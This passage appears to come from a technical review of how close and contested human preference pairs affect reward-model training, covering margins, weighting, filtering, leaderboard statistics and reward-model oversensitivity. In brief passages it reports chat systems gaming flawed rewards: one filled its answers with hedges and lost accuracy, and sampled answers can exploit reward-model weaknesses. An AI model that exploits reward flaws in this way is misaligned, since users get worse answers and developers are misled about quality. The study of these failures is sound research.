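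The strongly contested pairs in *Diverging Preferences* are evidence that raters sometimes disagree even when responses are not close. On 11% of the response pairs in MultiPref, at least one rater strongly prefers one response and at least one strongly prefers the other. Four raters can be matched in six ways, and on these contested pairs, between one and four of those matches are strongly opposed. Two randomly chosen raters would therefore be strongly opposed on about 2% to 7% of all response pairs. The same reasoning gives about 2% to 10% for HelpSteer2.

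MultiPref's two experts disagreed on about half of its pairs. Strong opposition occurred on at most 7% of pairs, so it would account for at most about a seventh of the disagreement between two people. This comparison is rough because the 7% covers crowdworkers as well as experts. Among the graduate students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, the share was higher, about a third, but the study counted opposite choices as strong even if only one of the two people called the difference large.

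Most disagreement between two raters is therefore mild, which fits the idea that it falls mainly on close pairs. But a mild preference can be a lasting one. Someone who slightly prefers short answers may choose them every time, and a reward model that could recognize this pattern could learn from it. People in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also failed to repeat about a quarter of their "much better" choices, so a strong preference may not last. Counting strong preferences can therefore overstate or understate the role of taste, and only repeat votes from several raters on the same pairs would correct the error.

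How much this matters depends on what the developer wants to build. If one system must give everyone the same answer, an evenly contested pair resembles a near tie in that either response satisfies about as many people as the other. But in the worked example, either answer would give 30 of the 100 raters a response they consistently reject, whereas in a true tie no one would get such a response.

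## Training on clear pairs and on close pairs

A wrong choice on a near tie does little harm by itself. But real training data contain both close and clear pairs, and the near-random labels on close pairs would do far more harm if they also spoiled what a model learns from clear ones. Training experiments provide evidence about this, and also show whether models learn large differences in quality better than small ones.

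### Accuracy at each strength of preference

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained an early family of chat models on more than a million human comparisons. Annotators picked the better of two responses and rated it significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. They also used the last rating when they were unsure. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, then tested both on comparisons held out from training.

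| Annotator's rating of the chosen response | Safety model on safety pairs | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | Safety model on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% | 64.6% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% | 57.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% | 53.8% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% | 52.2% |
| All pairs | 64.5% | 63.2% | 56.2% |

Overall, the safety and helpfulness models each matched the annotators' choices less than two-thirds of the time in their own areas. But when annotators called a response significantly better, the safety model matched 94% of their choices and the helpfulness model 81%. Accuracy fell steadily as the annotators' preferences got weaker, and on the closest pairs both models were only about five percentage points more accurate than guessing.

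That looks like a failure to learn fine differences. However, the annotators' own choices are also less reliable on such pairs, and Touvron and colleagues report that annotators agreed less often on them. The measured accuracy depends on both the model and the labels. If a share p of annotators prefer the more popular response, and the model picks that response with probability a, then

Measured accuracy = a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p)

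The second term covers lucky matches, where both the model and the annotator pick the less popular response.

| How annotators split | Model picks the majority preference 60% of the time | 80% of the time | Always |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | 51% | 53% | 55% |
| 75–25 | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| 95–5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |

A model could score 55% by always picking the majority preference on pairs that split 55–45, or by picking it only 60% of the time on pairs that split 75–25. The first model has nothing left to learn about which response most people prefer, while the second has a lot. Determining which case applies to the Llama 2 models would require several votes on each of the closest test pairs.

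Noisy labels also make differences between models harder to measure. On the helpfulness pairs, the helpfulness model beat the safety model by 16 points where annotators saw a large difference, but by only 2.5 points on the closest pairs. Its real advantage may also have shrunk on those pairs, but noise would reduce the measured gap anyway. When annotators split 55–45 on a pair, even a perfect model beats a coin flip by only five points.

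Label noise doesn't explain the whole shortfall, because the models had not yet reached the highest accuracy possible with noisy labels. Accuracy was still rising with more data when Meta finished collecting comparisons, and larger reward models did better than smaller ones on the same amount of data.

RewardBench, a public test for reward models, has a fixed right answer for each pair of responses. Its Chat category pairs a bad response with a good one, and Chat-Hard pairs a good response with a great one, according to *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). A reward model trained for that paper with the standard Bradley-Terry method scored 97.5% on Chat and 80.3% on Chat-Hard. The model therefore did worse on smaller differences even when the right answer didn't come from a noisy vote.

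Some of that drop has another cause. Several parts of Chat-Hard are adversarial, meaning their creators designed them to mislead a judge, and others use GPT-4's judgment as the correct answer. Wang and colleagues' best model scored 95.0% on one part that has human labels and isn't adversarial, but 76.1% and 88.8% on the two adversarial parts with human labels.

### Teaching a model how large the difference is

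Ordinary training keeps only the winner of each comparison. Touvron and colleagues used the strength ratings as well, by adding a *margin* to the training rule. Training lowers a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the annotator's choice:

Penalty = −log( 1 / (1 + e^−(d − m)) )

Here d is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one, and m is the margin. With a margin of zero, this is the ordinary rule. If the chosen response is one point ahead, the ordinary penalty is 0.31. With a margin of 1, the formula treats the two responses as equal and the penalty rises to 0.69, so the model has to push their scores further apart to reduce it.

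The team set larger margins for stronger preferences. The small margins were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the four ratings, from strongest to weakest, and the large margins were 3, 2, 1 and 0. On the clearest helpfulness pairs, accuracy rose from 79.1% without a margin to 80.4% with the small margins and 80.7% with the large ones. On the closest pairs, it was 54.5% without a margin, 55.0% with the small margins and 54.3% with the large ones.

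Touvron and colleagues conclude that a large margin helps on clear pairs and hurts on similar ones. But accuracy on similar pairs was only 0.2 points lower than with no margin, a difference that could easily be chance. The small margin improved accuracy at every strength of preference, including on the closest pairs, where the margin was zero. At least in this experiment, emphasizing large differences did almost no harm to accuracy on small ones.

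They also claim that accuracy on distinct responses "matters the most" for the quality of the chat model. They present this as a judgment rather than an experimental result, but their training method makes it plausible. The chat model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and the chat model then trained on the highest-scoring answer. Training on a close runner-up by mistake would do much less harm than training on a poor answer.

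The earlier calculation placed the greatest expected harm at moderate gaps, assuming that mistakes on very clear pairs almost never happen. But the helpfulness model contradicted about one in five of the choices that annotators called significantly better, so improving on those pairs was probably worth more than the calculation suggests.

Wang and colleagues at Nvidia used the ratings differently. Their annotators could call a response slightly better, better or much better, and the team multiplied the ordinary penalty by 1, 2 or 3 accordingly. Unlike a margin, this weighting doesn't require the scores to be any particular distance apart. If annotators call a response much better and the model scores it one point higher than the other, the penalty is 0.94 with weighting but 2.13 with a margin of 3, even though the model has picked the right response. If the model scores it three points lower,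 weighting gives the larger penalty, 9.15 against 6.00.

Weighting should also make training less sensitive to label errors. Wang and colleagues point out that annotators make more mistakes when the preference is slight, and those labels get the least weight.

On RewardBench, the ordinary rule and the margin both scored 91.5%, and weighting scored 92.7%. When the team started from a model that could already predict helpfulness ratings, the scores were 92.7%, 93.0% and 93.7%, in the same order. This suggests that weighting works best, but the team used RewardBench scores to choose which saved version of each model to report, which makes small differences less trustworthy.

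The advantage largely disappeared when the team trained chat systems directly on the comparisons with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. On Arena Hard, where an AI judges responses to difficult user requests, the systems scored 52.8 with the ordinary rule, 52.6 with a margin and 52.9 with weighting. Each score has an uncertainty of about three points.

### Replacing clear pairs with close ones

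Gooding and Mansoor tested how rater agreement on the training pairs affects a reward model. From OpenAI's summary comparisons, they took pairs with more than one vote and built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one had a mixture that reflected the range in the original data, and one was a random sample. They trained a reward model on each set and tested all four models on the same 1,267 randomly chosen comparisons.

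The model trained on the low-agreement set was clearly the worst and improved most slowly during training, while the mixed set produced the most accurate model. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that a model benefits from seeing both easy and difficult examples, and that a model trained only on high-agreement pairs may learn superficial signs of quality.

They then compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

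| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| High agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixed | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

These results confirm that the low-agreement set was poor training data, but they don't show that the mixed set was the best. Averaged over the four qualities, the mixed and high-agreement sets both scored 0.57, and the random set scored higher, at 0.63. The mixed set did particularly badly on factual consistency, which may be the most important of the four.

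Gooding and Mansoor also note that the random and mixed sets had a similar spread of agreement, yet the models trained on them differ by 0.34 on factual consistency. If similar samples can produce such different models, the smaller advantage of mixed pairs over high-agreement ones is uncertain too.

Finally, they used each reward model to train a small summarizing system. The mixed set again did best and the low-agreement set worst. But they measured this with ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one and is a rough guide to quality.

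All four sets were the same size, so every close pair replaced a clearer one. The experiment shows that close pairs are a poor substitute for clear pairs, but not that a developer who already has clear pairs should discard the close ones.

### Dropping the close pairs

Stiennon and colleagues tried discarding low-confidence labels in the original summarization project. Labelers rated their confidence in each choice on a nine-point scale. For each labeler, the team found the confidence level above which choices should match the researchers' 80% of the time. Labels below that level improved the reward model less than labels above it, but removing them made the model worse. Leaving out labelers with poorer agreement didn't help either.

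The number of votes needed to detect a preference varies roughly with the inverse square of its lead, so one label that is right 80% of the time (a lead of 0.6) provides about as much information as nine that are right 60% of the time (a lead of 0.2). The weaker label still adds a little as long as its errors are random, and OpenAI had already paid for it.

When the team chose between finished reward models, however, it tested them only on high-confidence labels. This is consistent with using weak labels in training, where they add evidence, because in a test they mostly make it harder to tell a good model from a mediocre one.

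Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that dropping close pairs helps (*Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*). They trained a reward model on about 120,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, then measured the gap between its scores for the two responses in each pair. They kept only the pairs with the widest gaps, trained a new reward model on those, and used it to train a chat system. GPT-4 judged how often the system's answers beat the responses that annotators had preferred in the test data.

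| Starting model | Win rate with all pairs | Random subset | Pairs with the widest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

The last two columns give the best result from several subset sizes. The best filtered subsets contained 40% to 60% of the data.

Picking the best of several results exaggerates the gains. With Mistral, a random subset beat the full data by 4.5 points, although discarding pairs at random shouldn't help. Filtering produced larger gains over the full data, of 5 to 11 points, and beat random subsets at nearly every size.

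The filtered reward models may not have been better judges. They matched annotators' choices about as often as the unfiltered one did. They gave those choices a higher average probability, but a model can do that by spreading its scores further apart, without changing which response it prefers. A wider spread also affects the next stage of training. Unless the training method rescales the scores, doubling them all has the same effect as halving the penalty for moving away from the system's original way of writing.

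Stronger training could therefore explain part of the improvement, but probably not all of it, because filtering also raised the win rate from 66.8% to 73.6% for a system trained with DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model.

A more serious problem is that GPT-4 was the judge. When Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel 512 of the training pairs, it agreed with the original labels 83% of the time in the fifth of pairs with the widest gaps, but less than half the time in the fifth with the narrowest. The filter therefore removed many labels that GPT-4 disagreed with, so human judges might have seen a smaller improvement.

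Lin and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the filter. For each pair, they compare the training penalty when the preferred response wins with the average penalty over many repeated votes. If p is the chance that the preferred response wins, the two penalties differ by (1 − p) × d. Under Bradley-Terry this equals d / (1 + e^d), which is also the expected loss from following one vote. It is zero for an exact tie, so the argument, worked out pair by pair, gives no reason to drop exact ties. Lin and colleagues conclude otherwise because they average (1 − p) and d separately, although both depend on the same gap.

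Their experiments also suggest a limit to filtering, since performance generally dropped when they kept too little of the data. They suspect that very clear pairs alone teach an oversimplified idea of what people prefer, which is close to Gooding and Mansoor's worry about high-agreement data. Keeping only the pairs with the narrowest gaps was far worse and produced reward models with less than 50% accuracy.

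### Contested pairs and recorded ties

Wang and colleagues also filtered their data, but mainly by annotators' ratings. Three to five annotators compared each pair, and the team used the three most similar ratings. It dropped 10% of pairs because even those three ratings were far apart, and another 22% because the average of the three rounded to zero.

The 10% and the 22% reflect different kinds of disagreement. In the 10%, annotators took opposite sides and at least one had more than a slight preference. The 22% were much closer to ties. Annotators could not declare a tie, so a pair that passed the first filter could average zero only if all three said "slightly better" and split 2–1.

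Restoring the 10% lowered the RewardBench score from 93.7% to 92.7%. The team published no such test for the 22%, so the result supports dropping strongly contested pairs but provides little evidence about near ties. Wang and colleagues also report that a version of kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.88 after all the filtering, but discarding disagreement always raises a measure of agreement.

Dropping a near tie loses information that a recorded tie would keep. Suppose raters don't care whether a summary mentions the writer's age. If they have to choose, their votes will cancel over many pairs, but in a small dataset the model may learn a false preference by luck. If the developer drops those pairs, nothing in the data shows that age is irrelevant. A recorded tie does show it. One way to train on a tie is to average the penalties for two opposite votes:

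Penalty for a tie = ½ × (penalty if A had won) + ½ × (penalty if B had won)

The loss on a pair recorded as a tie is lowest when the model gives both responses the same score. Forced votes on an exact tie have the same effect on average, but recording the tie removes the random variation in those votes.

Meta set the margin to zero for pairs in the "negligibly better or unsure" category but still trained the reward model to score the chosen response higher.

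A tie option also has a drawback. Wang and colleagues left it out so that annotators would look harder for small differences, and they have some evidence that this worked. The annotators also rated each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale. When two responses had the same rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them 45.5% of the time. With a tie option, many of those preferences might have gone unrecorded.

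The same study indirectly tests training with ties. One of its reward models learned to predict the helpfulness ratings, so its training data included many pairs of responses to the same prompt that had the same score. It reached 93.0% on RewardBench, compared with 91.5% for the ordinary comparison model and 92.7% for the weighted one. The ratings differed from the comparisons in other ways, so this doesn't isolate the effect of ties, but it suggests that a model can learn from equal ratings without becoming less accurate on clear differences.

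### How noise on hard cases can affect easy ones

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, explain how close cases could damage what a model learns from clear ones. They study labels for single items, such as whether a phrase is a metaphor, but the reasoning also applies to response pairs. In their model, annotators always agree on easy items and flip a coin on hard ones. Kappa is then roughly the share of easy items, so even a kappa of 0.8, which many researchers consider good, means that about a fifth of the items are hard.

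*Hard case bias* refers to mistakes on easy test items caused by hard items in the training data. Mislabeling spread evenly over all items does little harm, because correct labels on similar items outnumber the wrong ones. But hard items probably cluster. If certain features make an item hard, then most items with those features will have labels as random as a coin flip.

Suppose all the near ties in a dataset are pairs of poems, and there are no reliable labels on other poems to offset the random labels on these pairs. If the random labels happen to favor rhyme, the reward model may learn to reward rhyme in general and score a rhyming complaint letter above a much better one that doesn't rhyme.

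How much harm this does depends on how the model learns. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman report two results from a companion article. One is that, for a method that picks the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the training labels, the worst-case hard case bias shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of items. Coin flips even out at the same rate, so fitting the noise lowers the training error rate by less as the data grows.

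The other result is that the voted perceptron, a popular method at the time, can keep the same hard case bias no matter how much data it has. A perceptron changes its weights whenever it gets a training item wrong. The labels on hard items are coin flips, so it gets about half of them wrong whatever its weights are, and these items keep changing the weights throughout training.

Reward models use neither method. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, opposite votes on a near tie pull the scores in opposite directions and cancel on average, so the perceptron result doesn't directly apply. That result still shows that collecting more data won't necessarily remove the damage. But in OpenAI's summarization project, adding low-confidence labels improved the reward model, so any harm they did on clear pairs was smaller than the benefit.

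The evidence for clustering also gives reason to doubt that annotators label hard cases by coin flip. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman cite a study in which a classifier trained on one annotator's labels agreed much better with that annotator than with another. This could not happen if the hard labels were random, so it suggests lasting differences between annotators. But when Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's own annotators returned to a set of metaphors after four to eight weeks, they withdrew some of their earlier labels, which fits coin-flipping better. Hard cases probably include some on which annotators consistently differ and some on which they guess.

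### Why the experiments disagree

Filtering made OpenAI's reward model worse, but it improved Lin and colleagues' reward model, or at least the systems trained with that model. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference. Lin and colleagues could discard half their dataset and still have about 60,000 pairs, but Wang and colleagues also got better results from filtering, with only about 7,000 pairs left.

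The quality of the discarded labels is a better explanation. OpenAI trained its labelers, answered their questions and dismissed the least accurate, so even their hesitant choices carried some information. The Anthropic data were probably noisier. According to Wang and colleagues, a model trained on it scored no more than 60% on Chat-Hard. The same type of model scored above 80% after training on Nvidia's much smaller HelpSteer2 dataset.

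The studies also used different criteria to remove data. OpenAI's filter removed choices that people made without confidence, and Nvidia's removed pairs on which people disagreed. Lin and colleagues removed pairs to which a reward model gave similar scores. Some of these were near ties, but others may have had a clear winner that the reward model hadn't learned to recognize. Those pairs could have been the most useful to keep.

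How much filtering helps depends on the training rule, because filtering is an extreme form of weighting that gives zero weight to every pair that fails the test. If slight preferences already count a third as much as strong ones, as in Nvidia's best model, there is less to gain from dropping them altogether.

Finally, the tests measure different skills. RewardBench consists largely of pairs with a designated right answer, so a model trained without near ties loses little there. A test on randomly chosen human comparisons includes many close pairs, and its labels are noisy. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman consider a test set of 900 items on which two annotators agreed, where up to 125 of the agreements could be luck. Two systems that are equally good on the easy items could differ by chance by as many as 35 correct answers, or 3.9% of the test. A test of only clear pairs avoids most of that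 noise, but it can't show whether a model has learned any fine distinctions.

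## What happens when a model's own answers become hard to tell apart

The training experiments in the previous section started from a fixed set of response pairs, but the pairs change as a system improves. The system writes several answers to a prompt, raters compare them, the system trains on the winners, and the improved version writes the next batch. Even if raters are good at teaching large differences in quality, the system's answers may eventually stop differing that much.

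### Progress depends on how much the answers vary

Raters in this process only compare answers from the same system and never have to score them on an absolute scale. Even after the system improves a lot, they can still pick clear winners as long as its answers to the same prompt differ enough in quality for them to notice. For example, a system that now writes good research reports may still misread a key source in one report out of three.

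A short calculation shows what happens when the answers vary less. If two answers differ by d points on the Bradley-Terry scale, the better one is d/2 above the pair's average and the worse one is d/2 below it. A rater picks the better one with probability p. On average, the chosen answer therefore beats the pair's average by

Gain = (d / 2) × (2p − 1)

Suppose each round of training raises the system's average by this amount. Suppose also that the gap starts at 4 and shrinks by a fifth each round, because training on winners makes the answers more alike. The last column shows the gain if a perfect judge picked every winner.

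| Round | Gap between two answers | Chance that a rater picks the better one | Gain from one vote | Gain with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 98% | 1.93 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 89% | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 74% | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 63% | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 13 | 0.3 | 57% | 0.02 | 0.14 |

In the first five rounds, single votes improve the system by 5.8 points, or 87% of what a perfect judge would achieve. In all the later rounds combined, they add only 1.1 points out of a possible 3.3. Once the difference in quality between two answers is small, halving it cuts the gain from a vote to about a quarter, because choosing the better answer helps half as much and the rater's advantage over chance is also halved.

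In this example, output quality levels off 6.9 points above where it started, compared with 10 under a perfect judge. Rater noise accounts for the 3.1-point difference. Progress stops even under the perfect judge, because the system's answers become identical. Anything that makes the answers vary again, such as harder prompts, restarts progress under either judge.

The OpenAI summarization project offers a hint about how quickly the gap shrinks in real systems. Its researchers agreed on 65% of pairs from the system trained for high scores and 73% of pairs from systems that only imitated human summaries. If the gap were the same for every pair within a group, the gain from one vote would be about 40% lower for the trained system.

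Developers can also look for wider gaps in quality by sampling more answers. If quality follows a bell curve, the best and worst of 16 answers are on average about three times as far apart as two random ones. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) drew 16 answers to each prompt and varied the randomness setting to make them more diverse. However, a reward model usually has to find the best of the 16. Frick and colleagues point out that a larger sample is also more likely to contain an answer that exploits the reward model's weaknesses.

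### Measuring small gains in bulk

Developers don't have to rely on single answers. They can compare whole systems, where an advantage too small to see on one pair may show up in the total. Near a win rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.25 / number of comparisons)

With 2,400 comparisons, the 95% margin of error is about 2 percentage points, so a measured win rate of 52% is just enough to exclude 50%. This holds only if the comparisons are independent, and 2,400 votes on the same ten prompts would not be. A system with a true win rate of 52% will still measure below 52% in about half of such tests, so detecting its advantage four times out of five takes about 4,900 comparisons.

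Small gains can also add up. A 52% win rate corresponds to a gap of 0.08 on the Bradley-Terry scale, so ten such improvements make a gap of 0.8, and the final version should beat the original about 69% of the time. Testing all ten at 4,900 comparisons each would take 49,000 comparisons, fewer than the 65,000 OpenAI collected for its summarization project. The developer would still have to come up with ten better versions, because these tests only show which version to keep.

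Arena (2026), the chatbot comparison site, runs such tests on a large scale. Its text leaderboard for November 22, 2026 uses 9.2 million votes on 427 models and ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first. A more detailed Arena table, with nearly the same scores for the leaders, adds vote counts and margins of error. Its last column shows the *rank spread*, which Arena defines as the best and worst ranks a model could hold within all the models' margins of error.

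| Rank | Developer | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1 to 3 |
| 2 | Google | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1 to 3 |
| 3 | Meta | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1 to 8 |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3 to 10 |
| 5 | Anthropic | 1504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3 to 10 |
| 50 | SpaceXAI | 1471 ± 4 | 64,196 | 29 to 61 |

On the usual scale for such ratings, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 14 points means a win rate of 52%. The system in first place would beat the one in fourth place 53% of the time and the one in fiftieth place only 58% of the time. There are still enough votes to separate first place from fourth, but not from second, and a direct test of the 4-point difference between the top two would take about 29,000 comparisons.

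Visitors may still see differences between the answers of systems with close scores. The vote counts in Arena's tables with and without ties suggest that visitors declared a tie in 23% to 26% of votes on each of the top six systems, compared with about 32% for an older Anthropic model with nearly 195,000 votes. If visitors were finding the best systems' answers harder to tell apart, ties should have become more common. This comparison is only suggestive, because the older model faced different opponents and prompts, and some ties may mean that both answers were bad.

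### Ranking systems and judging answers

Two systems can have almost the same leaderboard score for different reasons. If one beats the other 52% of the time, every pair of answers might split raters 52–48. Or the first system might clearly win on 52% of prompts and clearly lose on the rest. Single votes would teach a model very little in the first case and a great deal in the second.

Conversely, a judge can rank systems well but be poor at choosing between individual answers. Frick and colleagues tested reward models on 16,038 human votes about answers from 20 systems. One of them, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, matched the human choice on only 56.6% of pairs, but its ranking of the systems was almost the same as the human one, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Each system appeared in about 1,600 pairs, so errors on individual pairs could cancel out.

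They then used nine reward models to train copies of the same small chat model, and collected 12,190 votes from Arena visitors on the results. The copy trained with the Skywork model scored 1173, no better than the original's 1178 given the margin of error. Another reward model, Athene-RM-70B, ranked the 20 systems slightly less accurately (0.93) but matched 66.6% of individual choices, and the copy trained with it scored 1216.

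Across the nine reward models, accuracy on individual pairs was the best predictor of how good the trained system would be, while rank correlation had almost no predictive value. Nine models and one round of training are limited evidence, but a plausible explanation is that training requires information about which answer to imitate, and a ranking of systems doesn't provide it. Bulk comparisons can therefore confirm that a system has improved, but they don't replace judgments of individual answers as a training signal.

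### More votes also measure shared bias more precisely

If two systems are equally good but one wins 52% of the time because visitors like its bold text, a few thousand votes will make that system look reliably better.

Presentation is associated with differences of about this size. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a government-backed French site similar to Arena. They estimated how the odds of winning varied with features such as length, formatting and vocabulary, after accounting for which model wrote each answer. A one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 11.0% higher odds of winning, and the same increase in length with 8.3% higher odds. Between otherwise equal answers, those odds would correspond to win rates of 52.6% and 52.0%.

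Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten ranks. But these are associations, and a longer answer may win because it is more complete. Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign that the new ranking agreed better with independent tests of ability, as it should have if the adjustment had removed only bias. Separating bias from quality would take an experiment that changed the presentation and kept the content fixed.

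A preference for bold text should matter most when two answers are close in quality. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if bold text raises an answer's odds of winning by 11%, its win rate rises from 50% to 52.6% against an equally good answer, but only from 98.2% to 98.4% if it was already 4 points better in log-odds. A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that tests this prediction by separating close votes from clear ones.

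In the Compar:IA results, the association with bold text was larger among the lowest-rated models (20.3% higher odds) than among the highest-rated (13.5%), so there is no sign that formatting matters more once models are good. But the comparison groups models by rating, and two models with similar ratings can still give answers of very different quality.

### Reward models that see differences between equal answers

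Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, show that popular reward models often give different scores to equally good responses, which they call *oversensitivity*. One example prompt asks for the name of a 2019 Wimbledon winner. Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah both won titles there that year, so either name is correct. One reward model gave Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3, slightly below the −18.8 it gave Jack Sock, who didn't win anything there that year.

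Training then acts on these differences. Common methods compare each answer's score with the average for a batch of answers to the same prompt, and reward the answers above it. If all the answers are equally good, the system learns only whatever made their scores differ. Many methods also rescale the scores by their spread, so scores of 5.0 and 5.1 can change the system as much as scores of 0 and 10. Near ties only slowed progress in the repeated-improvement example, but with an oversensitive reward model, the system keeps changing in a direction unrelated to quality.

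Viswanathan and colleagues measure *discriminative ability*, the chance that the better of two unequal responses gets a higher score, separately from *specificity*, the chance that two equally good responses get the same score. Both measures use a tolerance, so a very small difference in score counts as a tie. Ordinary tests of reward models mostly measure discriminative ability, because they use pairs in which one response is assumed to be better.

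They address this by grouping responses with similar scores. They run the reward model four extra times on each response, randomly switching off about 2% of the network each time, to measure how much the score varies. Responses whose scores are probably within a set distance of each other go into one group and get the same whole-number reward. The method doesn't require retraining the reward model, but it slowed the chat system's training by about 15%.

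They tested four reward models on prompts with several correct answers:

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, original scores | Discriminative ability, grouped | Specificity, original scores | Specificity, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 56.0% |

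The original scores separated right answers from wrong ones very well, but they also differed between equally good answers more than half the time. Grouping reduced these false distinctions but made the scores somewhat worse at separating right from wrong. Viswanathan and colleagues call this loss modest, which is fair for the two Skywork models but less so for GRM, which lost 14 points. On a stricter measure, which requires every correct answer to outscore every wrong one, Skywork V1 fell from 99.0% to 74.5%, so some groups evidently contained both right and wrong answers.

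A controlled experiment shows how near ties can damage what a system learns from clear pairs. Researchers trained a reward model on pairs of answers, 80% of which had one correct and one wrong answer. In the other 20%, the answers were equally correct or equally wrong, and the researchers labeled the one with more hedging words, such as "possibly" and "maybe", as better. A chat system trained on the raw scores improved at the task at first, then got worse as it filled its answers with hedges. For example, it began its answer to a riddle with "You could be a Casino possibly". A system trained on grouped scores hedged less and stayed accurate.

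In the previous section, random labels on near ties mostly canceled out. These labels didn't, because they all favored the same style.

The team also trained a small chat model with each of the four real reward models and tested it on math problems and on following instructions. The choice between raw and grouped scores made the largest difference with ArmoRM. Before this training, the chat model scored 47.2 on MATH, a set of competition problems. In one setting, training on ArmoRM's raw scores lowered this to 20.8 on average, while training on the grouped scores lowered it to 45.1.

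In 10 of 24 comparisons between raw and grouped scores, grouping did better by more than one standard deviation, and Viswanathan and colleagues report no case in which it did worse by that standard. But with only three runs per result, this standard is weak. In one case, grouping lowered the average MATH score from 51.6 to 33.4, which didn't count as worse because the runs varied so widely.

All the tests used one starting model and questions whose answers a program could check, so they don't show whether grouping discards small but real differences in the quality of an essay or a report. The theory behind the method assumes that quality comes in a limited number of levels, which resembles Luce's idea of differences too small to notice. If quality is continuous, the method discards some real differences.

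### When a fine distinction matters

Suppose a system writes two poems and readers enjoy them equally. Failing to choose between them does no harm, but a reward model may score one slightly higher, perhaps because it rhymes more. Over many rounds of training, the system might end up writing only rhyming poems, and readers who liked the variety would lose it even though no single choice was a mistake.

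In the earlier example, one of two similar medical answers contains a dangerous dose. To raters who don't know the correct dose, the pair is as much a near tie as the poems, but a wrong choice could do far more harm. Asking 2,400 such raters instead of 20 would only make it more certain that they have no preference, or that they prefer the answer with better formatting. In a separate analysis of formatting on Compar:IA, a one standard deviation increase in bold text was associated with 36% higher odds of winning in health conversations, compared with 22% across all topics, although the estimates for single topics are less certain.

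Grouping the reward model's scores wouldn't help with the medical answers either. The two would probably get the same reward, and if the reward model had picked up a faint sign of the error, grouping would erase it. Further rounds of training could make such errors harder to catch. The system would learn to fix the faults that raters notice, so readers would no longer see the clumsy sentences or muddled layouts that might have made them careful.

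The raters here lack information, which the developer can supply by adding a reference work to the task or by hiring raters who know the subject. A pharmacist who checked the doses would easily see which response was better.
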